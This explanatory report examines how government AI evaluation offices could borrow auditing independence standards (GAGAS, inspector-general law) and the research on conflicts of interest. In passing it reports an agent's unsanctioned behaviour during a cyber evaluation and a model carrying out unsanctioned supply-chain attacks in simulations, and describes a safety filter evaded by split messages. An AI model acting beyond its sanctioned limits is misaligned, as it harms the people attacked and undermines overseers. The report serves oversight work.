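# Independence and quality standards for government bodies that evaluate AI systems

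## Government AI evaluation offices and the auditing standards they could borrow

Government AI evaluation offices are public bodies that test AI models and report what they find. Two of the most prominent are the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), both of which go back to announcements in November 2023. Their findings bear on questions such as whether a model could help a novice make a chemical weapon or help a criminal break into a bank's computers. Outsiders can seldom repeat the tests, because they lack the same access to the model and often cannot see the questions, so anyone who uses the findings has to trust the office that produced them.

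The public relies largely on auditors to learn about a ministry's accounts or the results of a benefits programme, much as it relies on AI evaluation offices to learn about models. Auditors have had this role for much longer, and over several decades they have written down what they owe their readers. In the United States, these rules are the generally accepted government auditing standards (GAGAS), which most auditors call the Yellow Book. No law requires AI evaluation offices to follow GAGAS. Whether they should adopt parts of it anyway depends on how closely model testing resembles an audit.

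### From access to report

An office first needs access to the model, preferably before the company releases it. In the United States this depends on the company's consent. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reported that President Trump's June 2026 executive order on AI and cybersecurity does not compel companies to share information about their newest models. Under the order's voluntary scheme, the government asks participating developers to hand over certain powerful models for up to 30 days before selected "trusted partners" receive them, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Private contracts can also prohibit testing. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026), in *The Law of Evaluation*, describe an AI start-up that offered a law school a licence forbidding any "test or review" of the product,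 a clause the school had removed only in last-minute negotiations.

The office then chooses or builds its tests. One recent example is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed with CAISSI. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the government picked chemistry as the subject, experts curated the questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level training reviewed them. The questions are "dual-use", meaning that the same answer could serve a harmless or a harmful purpose. Scale withholds the data because developers' models tend to "overfit" to widely circulated tests. If a model has trained on a question, a right answer may reflect memory rather than ability. UK AISI also keeps the details of its methods confidential, to prevent manipulation, according to the British technology trade association techUK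 (2024). This secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to spot a bad test.

Testing a model takes computing power, and testing an agent that can operate a computer by itself also requires secure containment. In 2026 the AI Security Institute published an incident report on an agent's unsanctioned behaviour during a routine cyber evaluation, and then described the security changes it had made to its testing.

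Most of the judgment in an evaluation lies in interpreting the results. On DualChem, models generally got about half the questions right and the best got about two-thirds, and they usually answered even questions they had identified as potentially dual-use. To judge how dangerous a model is, evaluators also have to estimate its "uplift", the help it adds to what a person already knows or could easily look up. Ho and colleagues cite a 2023 RAND experiment in which plans for biological attacks made with language models were no more viable than those made with the internet alone. The models of 2023 are a poor guide to today's, but the comparison group is still the important part of the design, because without it, evaluators could have mistaken fluent, accurate answers for a dangerous capability.

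Finally, the office reports its findings to officials, the public or both. In September 2026 UK AISI published its finding that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. On 29 November the institute wrote directly to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, and the government put the letter online the next day (AI Security Institute, 2026). Other results never appear in full. According to techUK, the institute's early policy was to publish selected portions and withhold proprietary, sensitive or national-security information.

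### The two offices

CAISSI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Its present name followed a September 2026 executive order directing agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The center's mission page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, assigns it unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also examines foreign systems for backdoors and other security flaws, and in 2026 it assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese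 company Z.ai. CAISSI is not a regulator; it works through voluntary agreements with developers and cannot block a release. By November 2026 it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

UK AISI was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, when it became the AI Security Institute. The government's website now lists it as part of the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of the British government, although the institute's own site still names its former home, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its tests cover cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, the strength of a model's safeguards, and influence on people, according to *AI Security Institute* (2025), a UK government factsheet on the institute's first public overview of its results.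 UK AISI is not a regulator either, and it does not certify systems as "safe" or "unsafe". techUK reported that the institute regards its evaluations as early warnings and itself as a "supplementary layer of oversight". *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) finds that the institute is in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow.

### Audit, attestation, inspection, evaluation and testing

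People often use these words interchangeably, and the differences affect which rules an AI office could sensibly borrow.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which issues GAGAS, defines two main types of audit in *Types of GAGAS Engagements*. In a financial audit, the auditor assesses whether an organisation presents its finances fairly under recognised accounting criteria. In a performance audit, the auditor examines whether a programme meets its goals, what it costs, whether it complies with the law, or what would probably happen if it were changed.

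In an attestation engagement, the auditor measures a subject matter, or another party's claim about it, against suitable criteria. The subject matter can be nonfinancial, and GAO's examples include the square footage of a building and a company's compliance with the law. The three types of engagement provide different levels of assurance. An examination ends in an opinion and gives as much assurance as a financial audit. A review gives limited assurance, in the form of a conclusion on whether anything needs material correction. In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the auditor carries out specified steps and reports the results without giving an opinion, and the parties who agreed on the steps are responsible for whether they were sufficient.

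Inspections are reviews of a particular operation or policy, usually narrower and quicker than a performance audit. In the US government, offices of inspectors general carry them out under separate standards. Programme evaluation is closer to social science. The Congressional Research Service's *Independent Evaluators of Federal Programs* quotes a 1993 statute that defines programme evaluation as an objective and systematic assessment of "the manner and extent to which Federal programs achieve intended objectives".

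Laboratory testing measures what happens to an object under controlled conditions. ABC News gives the example of the US highway safety agency, which crashes cars carrying dummies into walls, analyses the data and publishes it.

AI testing most resembles laboratory testing. The office puts a model in an artificial situation, records its behaviour and infers what it might do outside the test. However, a developer who knows the questions can spoil an AI test, whereas a carmaker can know exactly how a crash test works without spoiling the result. Crash testing also draws on decades of injury data, while UK AISI calls model evaluation ["a new and rapidly evolving science"].

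The AI Security Institute used those words of its own work, and added that it routinely iterates.

People seem to use the results more like an attestation. They want an outsider to report on a property of the model that the developer has an interest in describing favourably. A full examination needs criteria, however, and there is no settled threshold at which a chemistry score becomes unacceptable. Agreed-upon procedures avoid that problem, but the company would then help to set a test that it ought not to see. An AI office can therefore learn both from laboratory standards, which cover validating test methods and calibrating instruments, and from audit standards, which deal mainly with the tester and the tester's duties to people who cannot check the work themselves.

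### The Yellow Book and the bodies around it

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) is the audit agency of the US Congress. It examines how executive departments spend money and run programmes. Its head, the Comptroller General, issues the Generally Accepted Government Auditing Standards (GAGAS) after public comment and advice from a council of auditing experts.

An inspector general (IG) heads the internal audit and investigation office of a federal agency. IGs work inside the agencies they audit, but they report to Congress as well as to the agency head.

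The Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency (CIGIE) sets shared standards for inspector general offices, including standards for inspections, and organises peer reviews in which one office examines another's work.

GAO's *Government Auditing Standards 2024 Revision* (2024) lists the main statutes that make GAGAS compulsory. The Inspector General Act of 1978 requires federal inspectors general to follow GAGAS when they audit government programmes. The Chief Financial Officers Act of 1990, as later amended, applies the same requirement to audits of major agencies' financial statements, and a 2002 act extends it to most other agencies. The Single Audit Act Amendments of 1996 cover audits of state and local governments and nonprofit bodies that receive federal awards. Contracts and grant agreements can also require GAGAS, and many audit organisations, including some outside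 the United States, follow it voluntarily.

None of these provisions covers the testing of AI models by CAISI or UK AISI. The statutes concern audits of public bodies and public money, while the AI offices mostly test commercial products. GAGAS could apply to CAISI if it were itself audited, since the Commerce Department's IG would have to follow the standards in auditing the center as a government programme. An AI office is free to adopt GAGAS rules, but to claim full compliance it would have to fit its tests into one of the engagement types above, which could be awkward.

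GAGAS uses specific words to show how binding each provision is. According to GAO's *Complying with GAGAS*, "must" marks an unconditional requirement, which auditors follow in every case where it is relevant. "Should" is much stronger than in ordinary English, because auditors also follow these requirements except in rare circumstances. An auditor who departs from one must document the reason and show that an alternative procedure achieved the same purpose. GAO expects departures only where a specific procedure would not work in the case at hand. "May", "might" and "could" introduce guidance and impose no duty. This arrangement is useful for a young field because an AI office could replace a procedure designed for paper records, but would still have to show that the replacement does the same job.

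GAO issued the current version of its government auditing standards in February 2024, replacing the 2018 revision. The largest change was from "quality control" to "quality management". In a set of answers to auditors' questions, GAO's *Government Auditing Standards* (2025) acknowledges that under the older rules the link between an office's written policies and the quality of its audits was not always clear. Under the new rules, each office must identify what could go wrong in its own work and design its policies around those risks. The rules apply to any performance audit that started on 15 December 2025 or later. They also apply to financial audits, financial statement reviews and attestation work if the period under examination started on that day or later. Offices also had to have the new quality system in place by that date and have until 15 December 2026 to complete their first evaluation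 of it, though evidence on whether the change improves audits will take longer.

### Who checks the office

A model's developer has reasons to play down the model's dangers, so a government office checks the developer. Pressure from superiors, budget concerns and a desire to protect its reputation could also influence the office's findings, so somebody needs to check the office against a standard.

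Calling the office "independent" does not supply that standard. ABC News describes CAISI as "an independent division of the Commerce Department", and techUK called the British institute "an independent evaluator", yet both sit within the executive branch of their governments. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, found in 2010 that no federal statute or regulation gave a general definition of an independent evaluator. It considered location an incomplete guide, since an outside evaluator may still be beholden to someone and an inside one may produce unbiased work if, for instance, an expert panel reviews it. Officials have disagreed about this in practice. The White House budget office once told agencies that an independent evaluation should come from an unbiased party such as the Government Accountability Office or an inspector general, but later accepted evaluations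 by contractors the programme itself had hired.

The June 2026 executive order authorizes the director of the National Security Agency both to set the classified standard for powerful models and to decide which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the process includes no outsiders with the technical expertise to catch errors. This objection does not depend on distrusting the agency's motives, since honest experts make mistakes and often need someone else to find them.

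A government evaluation of an AI system can fail in at least four ways. Suppose an office tests a new model for chemical-weapons risk and the public hears of no serious problem. The finding may be biased because the office's head, fearing for its budget or hoping for a job at the company, chose weak tests or softened the conclusion. The testing may have been incompetent because the staff set the model up badly and so underestimated its capabilities. The finding may be unsupported because the staff ran a sound test of written answers, but the report drew conclusions about what a novice could achieve in a laboratory. Or the office may have found a serious danger and reported it accurately, but someone suppressed the report.

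From outside, all four cases look the same as a safe model, but they need different remedies. Protecting evaluators from dismissal does not fix a badly configured test, and excellent scientists cannot publish a report that their superiors have blocked. Ho and colleagues identify independence and resources as the two central institutional problems for AI evaluation, which covers bias well and competence in part. GAGAS is broader, with requirements on independence, competence, evidence, reporting, quality management and peer review. Auditors wrote these requirements for people who examine public programmes, so applying each one to people who examine models needs its own justification.

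## Seven threats to an evaluator's independence

In GAGAS, GAO addresses bias by stating that auditors must be independent of the body they audit. It divides independence into two parts. *Independence of mind* means that auditors can work free of influences that compromise their professional judgment, and so can act with integrity, objectivity and scepticism. *Independence in appearance* means that no circumstances would lead a reasonable and informed outsider to conclude that the auditors had lost those qualities.

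Independence of mind and independence in appearance can exist separately. An evaluator whose sister runs the safety team at an AI company might test the company's model scrupulously and report that it helps with nerve agents. That evaluator had independence of mind, but an outsider who learned about the sister would have reason to doubt the next report, especially a favourable one. Another evaluator might have no relatives, shares or old colleagues at the company, but have decided years ago that talk of AI-made weapons is hype, and so read every unclear result as harmless. This evaluator lacks independence of mind, but an outsider would find nothing wrong in the evaluator's file.

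The appearance of independence is easier to improve than independence itself, and organisations under criticism may be tempted to improve only the appearance. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) describes how American accountants responded to criticism in the 1980s. The profession set up new committees and intensified peer review, but did not pursue more tangible standards, the threat of discipline or new audit procedures.

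GAO also requires auditors to be independent of whoever is responsible for the subject of the audit, even if someone else asked for it. If a minister asked an AI office to test a company's model, the office would need to be independent of the company. The requirement applies from when the auditors sign an agreement or begin work, and for recurring audits it can continue from one report to the next. An office with a standing agreement to test a developer's models would therefore have to stay independent of the developer between tests too.

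### From finding a threat to stopping the work

GAO gives auditors a procedure to follow, because no list could cover every relationship that might bias them. Auditors first look for threats to independence at the level of the whole organisation, the team and the individual. They look again whenever the facts change, such as when someone joins the team.

They then judge how serious each threat is, and how serious the threats are together. For example, an evaluator might have once shared an office with a developer's safety chief, hope to work in industry and have only two weeks for a six-week test. None of these facts alone would worry most people, but the combination might. Threats are at what GAO calls an "acceptable level" if a reasonable and informed third party would probably conclude that the auditor is independent. Auditors have to imagine this third party as someone who has the skill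 and experience to assess their work and knows every relevant fact that the auditors know or ought to know.

If a threat is above the acceptable level, the auditors need a safeguard. They might consult an independent expert, ask a colleague from outside the team to review the work, have another audit organisation repeat part of it, or take the person with the conflict off the team. They record both the threat and the safeguard.

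If no safeguard is good enough, the auditors should decline the work, or stop if they have already started. GAO makes an exception for government auditors whom the law requires to do the work. They must disclose the problem and cannot claim full compliance with GAGAS.

### The seven threats

GAO requires auditors to consider seven categories of threat. The AI examples in this table are hypothetical.

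| Threat | What could bias the auditor | Example from the Yellow Book | Illustration from AI testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | A financial or other interest | A team member negotiates for a job with the audited body | An evaluator owns shares in the company whose model is under test |
| Self-review | Earlier work for the audited body | An audit office designs a management system and then reports on how well it works | An office writes training examples that teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, then measures how often it refuses |
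| Bias | Political, ideological, social or other convictions | A team member has strong preconceptions about a programme's objectives | An evaluator who has campaigned against all AI regulation decides whether a borderline result is alarming |
| Familiarity | A close or long relationship with the audited body's people | An auditor accepts valuable gifts from the audited body | One evaluator tests every model from the same company for five years, always with the same contact |
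| Undue influence | Pressure from outside the audit organisation | An outsider sets an unreasonable deadline for the report | A minister's adviser asks the office to drop a hacking test before a trade announcement |
| Management participation | Taking on management's role in the audited body | An auditor votes on the audited body's board | An evaluator sits on the developer's committee that approves model releases |
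| Structural | The audit office's place in government | An audit office reports to the officials whose work it audits | An office tests a model that its own department built, and reports to the official who ordered it |

Private evaluators of AI have already faced several of these threats. Developers commission and pay for some outside evaluations of their own models, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). This creates a self-interest threat for an evaluator who depends on the income. Developers have also demanded very short turnaround times, much like the unreasonable deadline in the table. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed to embedding independent evaluators in their labs with "employee-like" privileges. Closer access should improve the tests, but people who work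 beside a developer's staff for months are likely to form the relationships that create a familiarity threat. An office with a public budget doesn't depend on developers for income, but it can still face short deadlines because developers control its access.

The categories overlap. GAO treats an auditor's recent influential post at the audited body as a self-review threat, and as a management participation threat if the post was in senior management. The label makes little difference in practice because auditors have to judge the combined effect of the threats.

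Bias in the narrow GAGAS sense is awkward to apply to AI because many of the people competent to test a model have strong opinions about AI. Under GAO's standard, a preconception counts as bias only if it is strong enough to affect objectivity, which is hard for an outsider to establish. Kalkar and colleagues list political and ideological conflicts among the problems that need further research.

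The structural threat, as GAO defines it, fits AI offices imperfectly. The standard example is an audit office inside the chain of command it audits, whereas AI offices mostly test private companies' products. Under GAO's rules, an internal audit unit can count as an external auditor of outside parties such as contractors if nothing else impairs its independence. By that reasoning, CAISI could be structurally independent of OpenAI even if it had no protection from interference by the Commerce Secretary.

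A department that wants its country's AI companies to prosper may prefer a mild report. GAGAS treats this danger mainly as a threat of undue influence. GAO's examples include outsiders who restrict an office's funds, overrule its judgment about what a report should contain or put its auditors' jobs at risk.

### Helping the body under audit

Auditors often do other work for the bodies they audit, such as keeping accounts, building software or valuing property. GAO calls this work "nonaudit services". It matters for AI offices because people who can find a flaw in a model's safeguards often know how to fix it, and the developer may well ask them to.

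During an audit, auditors may answer questions, explain technical matters and pass on good practice, as long as this takes little time and does not become a separate project. They may generally also develop standards and methods for wide use, give training and advise legislatures. CAISSI's work on the chemistry benchmark DualChem seems closest to developing methods for wide use, since the benchmark is meant for testing many models rather than fixing one.

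When management asks for a larger service that could threaten independence, the auditors should check that it has named someone with enough skill, knowledge or experience to oversee the work. This person need not be able to do the work, but should be able to recognise a serious error in the result. Management must also agree to make the management decisions itself, evaluate the service and take responsibility for the results. The two sides record the service's purpose, scope and limits. These conditions would screen out few projects at AI developers, which would usually meet them easily because their engineers know the model better than any outside evaluator does.

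GAO bars other services outright. Auditors may not take over management's role by setting the audited body's policies, directing its employees, deciding which recommendations it will adopt or voting on its board. They also may not continuously monitor its internal controls, or hire or dismiss its staff. Under the computing rules, which are especially relevant to AI evaluators, auditors may not design or operate a system that will play a significant role in managing the operations under audit, or make more than insignificant changes to its source code.

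The one exception is that auditors may provide these services in performance audits and agreed-upon procedures engagements if the services are unrelated to the specific subject of the audit.

### A repair in March and an evaluation in June

Suppose that in March an AI office finds that a developer's filter for blocking questions about chemical weapons misses requests that a user has split across several messages. The developer asks for help, and two of the office's engineers spend three weeks repairing the filter. In June the developer asks the office to evaluate the filter before it releases a new model.

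The procedure starts in March, because GAO tells auditors to consider how a service would affect their audits before they agree to provide it. The office could have foreseen that it would test the filter again.

By June the office faces a self-review threat, since it would be judging its own repair. It also faces a self-interest threat, because a finding that the filter still leaks would embarrass it. GAO's example of this threat is an audit organisation that discovers a significant error in its own earlier service. If the engineers also decided how many harmless questions the filter could block by mistake, they made a decision that belonged to the developer's management.

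The seriousness of all this depends on what the engineers did during those three weeks:

- They may only have described the weakness and pointed to known remedies. A brief explanation would be routine advice, though three weeks of it begins to look like a separate project.
- They may have recommended a design, which the developer's engineers then approved, built and took responsibility for. The threat is larger, but safeguards might be enough.
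- They may have rewritten part of the filter's code. In that case they did what GAO bars auditors from doing.

GAO's guidance on computing covers software that is part of the internal control over the subject of an audit, which describes a chemical-weapons filter fairly well. This answers a possible defense of the office, that GAO wrote the rule on source code for financial and management systems and the filter is neither.

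Self-review can miss attacks because of blind spots as well as bias. Each AI test result is more objective than an audit opinion, because a filter either blocks a request or lets it through, but the evaluators still choose which requests to test. Engineers who have just repaired a filter against split messages will naturally try split messages, and may overlook in June whatever attack they overlooked in March, even if they are perfectly impartial. AI testing seems more exposed to this problem than ordinary auditing, since an attacker needs only one method that the testers did not think of.

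If the engineers only recommended a design, the office could keep them off the June team and ask another organisation, perhaps a foreign institute or a university laboratory, to attack the filter separately. The office would record the threats and both safeguards. Giving the job to a different team in the same office would achieve less, because GAO treats all the units of an audit organisation as one when assessing independence.

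If the engineers rewrote the code, the office should decline to evaluate the filter. It might still test the model's hacking ability, which the repair did not change. If a law required it to evaluate the filter anyway, it would have to disclose the conflict.

Perhaps nobody connects the two jobs until August, when the report is already online. The office would then have to work out whether recognising the threat in time would have changed the report. If it would have, GAO's rules require the office to tell the people who received the report, take the report off its website and post a notice of the removal. The office could then do more work and reissue the findings, or repost the original report if the extra work supported it.

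Under these rules, an office that refused to help in March might leave a known vulnerability unfixed for weeks, which could be worse for the public than a compromised evaluation in June. GAGAS allows the office to make the repair if someone else judges the result, but this requires a second organisation with the right skills and a developer willing to give it access.

### Can evaluators judge their own threats?

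The main objection to the whole procedure comes from psychology, and runs roughly as follows:

1. Auditors identify the threats to their own independence and judge how serious those threats are.
2. Conflicts of interest distort people's judgment, and people mostly fail to notice how much.
3. An auditor's judgment about a threat to independence is open to the same distortion.
4. So auditors with serious conflicts will tend to find them acceptable, and will not apply the safeguards they need.

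In *The Challenge of Auditor Independence*, Bazerman told the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, to forget about better training or stronger sanctions because only eliminating the conflicts of interest would solve the problem.

The first premise is plainly true of GAGAS, which tells auditors to use professional judgment throughout the procedure. The second rests on a large body of research that Moore and colleagues reviewed in 2006. They argue that deliberate corruption is probably the exception among professionals and that unconscious bias is far more common. They call the usual process "moral seduction" and illustrate it with four hypothetical annual audits. In the first year, the auditor lets a client keep an accounting practice that the rules barely permit. In the second, the client slightly breaks the rules, and the auditor ignores it, partly to justify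 the earlier decision. In the third, the auditor approves a clear violation to avoid admitting the first two mistakes, and by the fourth, the auditor and the client are both hiding what they did.

This sequence is a hypothesis about cases such as Enron, the energy company whose collapse also destroyed its auditor, Arthur Andersen. The paper is mostly theory and review, and it reports that researchers disagree about whether large consulting fees have biased audits. Still, an AI office could accept a weak test for one model and then find it hard to criticise the same test for the next one.

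Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 professional auditors at a large accounting firm five hypothetical cases in which the accounting rules had no clear answer. Half the auditors read that the company being audited had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. The first group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time, and the second 21%. A similar difference in the auditors' own valuations was not statistically significant.

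The effect is modest, but the participants were under only modest pressure, since none had a real client to please. They also had reason to be on their guard, because they had signed a consent form entitled "Auditor independence and bias" and had recently left Arthur Andersen after its conviction and closure.

The same researchers then ran two laboratory experiments with members of the public, 112 in each. Participants played the buyer or seller of a company, or an agent advising one of them. After advising their clients, the agents gave the experimenters a private estimate of the company's value, and earned extra money if it came close to an expert panel's figure of $14 million. Despite this incentive, the agents' estimates in the first of these experiments still favored their clients, averaging $17.6 million for sellers' agents and $9.8 million for buyers' agents.

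They were also poor judges of their own bias. Buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $0.1 million on average, but their estimates were $4.2 million below the experts'. In the second experiment, 57% of the agents bet that they were within $1.5 million of the experts, but only 25% were.

Some of the results fit the theory less well. When asked, agents admitted to a fair amount of bias, so they were at least partly aware of it, but they underestimated its size. Acting for one side was enough to bias their private estimates, and neither paying them according to their clients' success nor giving them a few minutes to get to know the client significantly increased that bias. This suggests that a fixed government salary would not by itself protect an evaluator who had come to feel like part of a developer's team.

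The third premise has weaker support. No participant in these experiments assessed a threat to their own independence, let alone with written criteria and a colleague checking the answer. The agents' poor estimates of their own bias make the premise plausible, but they were valuing a company, so extending the result to people applying GAGAS is an inference. Scholars have also disagreed about what to do while the evidence is incomplete. Nelson argued for trusting the auditing profession and gathering more data before reforming it. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006) replied in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* that doing nothing was riskier.

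### Why disclosure is not enough

Disclosing evaluators' conflicts of interest instead of removing them can make matters worse, according to *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005). In experiments of this kind, people guess a figure, such as the value of the coins in a jar, with help from advisers who earn more when the guess is too high. Disclosing the conflict could lead advisers to exaggerate further, and listeners did not discount the advice as much as they should have. The researchers argue that advisers feel freer to exaggerate once they have given a warning, and also expect listeners to discount their advice.

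Later results are mixed. Sah (2019) directly repeated work from *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) and found little or no sign that disclosure changed listeners' estimates, their accuracy or how far they discounted the advice. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, conclude that mandatory disclosure can worsen a conflict of interest and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

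*Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) reviews three sets of experiments in which disclosure did reduce bias. Disclosure helped when listeners received feedback and advisers had reputations to protect, when listeners could punish bad advice, and when advisers worked under a strong norm of putting clients first. Cain and Banker object that these experiments made lying unrealistically easy to identify. In one, advisers knew the true value to within a narrow range, so anyone who gave a figure outside it was obviously lying.

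Cain helped run the original studies and is not a neutral judge of their critics, but the objection also applies to AI. When evaluators decide whether a model gives a novice meaningful help with a weapon, there is seldom a known true value to check their judgment against. A statement in the June report that "this office helped to repair the filter" would be honest, but it would not tell readers how far to discount the result, and it might leave the evaluators feeling that they had done their duty. GAO seems to take a similar view. None of its example safeguards relies on disclosure alone, and auditors whom the law prevents from avoiding a conflict must state that they did not fully comply with its standards.

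### What outside review can add

Defenders of the procedure can answer the psychological objection by noting that GAGAS limits how much depends on the auditor's conscience. GAO makes some decisions for auditors, such as whether they may rewrite a system's code and then audit it. Most of its safeguards involve another person, and its documentation rules give reviewers evidence of how the auditors reached their judgments.

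Research gives this answer some support. According to Moore and colleagues, people who have to justify themselves to a client whose wishes they know tend to shift their judgments towards those wishes. But people reason more self-critically when they answer to someone whose expertise they respect and whose opinion they cannot easily guess. A good outside reviewer fits that description, at least until the evaluators learn the reviewer's preferences.

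A reviewer also needs enough authority to be heard. Arthur Andersen had a Professional Standards Group to hold its auditors to high standards of accuracy and independence. Moore and colleagues report that the firm's most senior people overruled the group's recommendations on Enron.

A more basic gap in the documentation rules is that auditors have to record a threat only if they decide it requires a safeguard. If they underestimate the threat, as the experiments suggest they might, they may record nothing for the reviewer to examine. Nonaudit services are partly an exception, because auditors have to record their agreement with management about the service. A GAGAS file would therefore probably include the March repair but might omit the lead evaluator's weekly tennis game with the developer's head of safety.

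Bazerman's remedy of eliminating conflicts would avoid this problem, but Moore and colleagues (Bazerman among them) accept that doing so completely would be prohibitively expensive. They propose narrower reforms for company audits. One is that auditors should only audit, which for an AI office would mean making no repairs. Another is that auditors should make their own assessments instead of approving the client's. That sounds like good advice for an office that might otherwise just check a developer's results, but in the 2010 experiment, having auditors make their own valuation before they saw the company's made no significant difference to their approval rate.

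*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) relies more on outside control. For private auditors of AI companies, it recommends mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation.

As a cheaper first step, a government office could have its staff record every service, interest and personal connection involving a developer, including those that seem trivial to them, such as the lead evaluator's weekly tennis. Someone outside the team could then decide which ones matter.

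## Who can remove the head, cut the budget or stop a report

Recording staff connections and having an outsider review them will do little for an evaluation office if an official who dislikes its findings can dismiss its head. Evaluators can sell their shares or leave a team, but they cannot change who appoints their head or who releases their money. Structural independence is mostly a matter of law, because safeguards over appointments, dismissals and funding have to come from a constitution or a statute.

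### What GAO accepts as structural independence

Under GAO's tests, an audit office generally counts as independent if it belongs to a different level of government from the body it audits, as when federal auditors examine a state programme, or to a different branch, as when a legislature's auditors examine a ministry.

An office in the same branch as the body it audits can qualify as independent if its head is chosen in one of four ways. Voters can elect the head directly. The legislature can elect or appoint the head, if it can also remove the head and receives the office's reports. A president or governor can appoint the head, if the legislature confirms the appointment, oversees or approves any removal, and receives the reports. A statutory board can also appoint the head, if only the board can remove that person and most of its members are independent of the organisation under audit.

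An office that fits none of these descriptions needs all seven of the following safeguards:

- a statute stops the audited body from abolishing the office;
- if the office's head loses the post, a statute requires the agency head to report the removal and the reasons to the legislature;
- a statute stops the audited body from interfering with the start, scope, timing or completion of an audit;
- a statute stops it from interfering with the report, including the findings and the time and manner of publication;
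- a statute requires the office to report regularly to the legislature or another independent governing body;
- a statute gives the office sole authority to choose, promote and dismiss its staff;
- a statute gives the office access to the records and people it needs.

An office that relies on this list should document how it meets each item and show the document to its peer reviewers. GAO introduced this approach in a 2002 amendment, accepting that an office with every listed protection could count as independent enough to report to outsiders.

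The list requires only that somebody tell the legislature about the head's dismissal, and does not protect the head from being dismissed. None of its seven tests covers the budget, so an office could pass them all with no protection for its funding.

Internal auditors face a different test because they work for management, whereas external auditors answer to people outside the audited body. The head of an internal audit unit must answer to the agency's head, deputy head or governing board, and report results to both the agency's leadership and its board. The unit must be outside the part of the agency under audit, have access to the board, and be far enough from political pressure to report without fear of reprisal. A unit that meets these conditions is independent when reporting to its own management, but that isn't enough for an office that wants the public to rely on its findings about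 its own department.

### How the Inspector General Act supplies the safeguards

Congress tried to build such protections into the executive branch with the Inspector General Act of 1978. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026) traces the model to investigations that found mismanagement in the programmes of the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare and weaknesses in its audit units. The Senate committee behind the act saw an "inherent conflict of interest" in letting officials control the audits of their own programmes.

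The act began with 12 IGs, and 70 now serve in the federal government under this and other statutes. The president appoints half of them with the Senate's consent, including the Commerce Department's. Agency heads appoint the others, mostly at smaller bodies. The law requires that IGs be chosen "without regard to political affiliation", based on integrity and ability in fields such as accounting, law and investigations.

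For most IGs, the act matches GAO's seven safeguards fairly closely.

| Safeguard in GAGAS | Provision in the Inspector General Act |
|---|---|
| Protection from abolition | The office exists by statute, so the agency cannot abolish it |
| Report of a removal | Congress receives written reasons 30 days in advance |
| No interference with an audit | The agency head has general supervision but, with some exceptions, cannot prevent an audit or investigation |
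| No interference with a report | The agency head may comment on the IG's six-monthly report but cannot alter it; the IG posts each audit report online within three days of submitting the final version |
| Regular reports to the legislature | Congress receives a report every six months, and urgent warnings sooner |
| Control of staff | The IG hires staff independently |
| Access to records | The IG has direct access to agency records and can subpoena documents |

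The urgent warning is known as a seven-day letter. An inspector general who finds a "particularly serious or flagrant" problem must immediately tell the agency head, who then has seven days to pass the letter to Congress unaltered.

The act requires more budget protection than GAGAS does. Each IG in the executive branch sends a separate budget estimate to the agency head. The president's budget must then show Congress the IG's original figure, the president's figure, and any complaint from the IG that the president's figure would "substantially inhibit" the office's work. This lets Congress see a proposed cut and reverse it, but doesn't guarantee the IG any money. IGs at larger agencies also have their own appropriations accounts, which makes it harder for an agency to move their money elsewhere. IGs at smaller agencies usually share the agency's account. The Congressional Research Service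 notes that one congressional investigation questioned whether the president was consistently following the budget rules.

The Attorney General and the secretaries of Defense, the Treasury and Homeland Security can stop an IG's audit if it would touch on matters such as intelligence, counterterrorism or a continuing criminal investigation. The directors of national intelligence and the CIA have similar powers under separate laws. Congress must be notified each time. The Commerce Secretary has no such power over the Commerce IG, but a law protecting an AI evaluation office might well include a national security exception, since the office's most important findings would often concern weapons or cyberattacks. That exception could cover much of what the office was set up to report.

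### What Congress added in 2022

Since 2008, presidents have had to notify Congress before removing an inspector general (IG). President Trump removed several in his first term with little explanation beyond a loss of confidence, according to a judge's later account, reported in Law&Crime's *Federal judge says it's 'obvious' Trump broke the law*. Congress responded in 2022 by requiring presidents to give a "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons", at least 30 days before the removal takes effect. The president must also tell Congress about any open or completed inquiry into the IG.

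The 2022 amendments also limited the use of "non-duty status". Without such a limit, a president could send the notice and bar the IG from the office the same day, so the 30-day notice period would serve little purpose.

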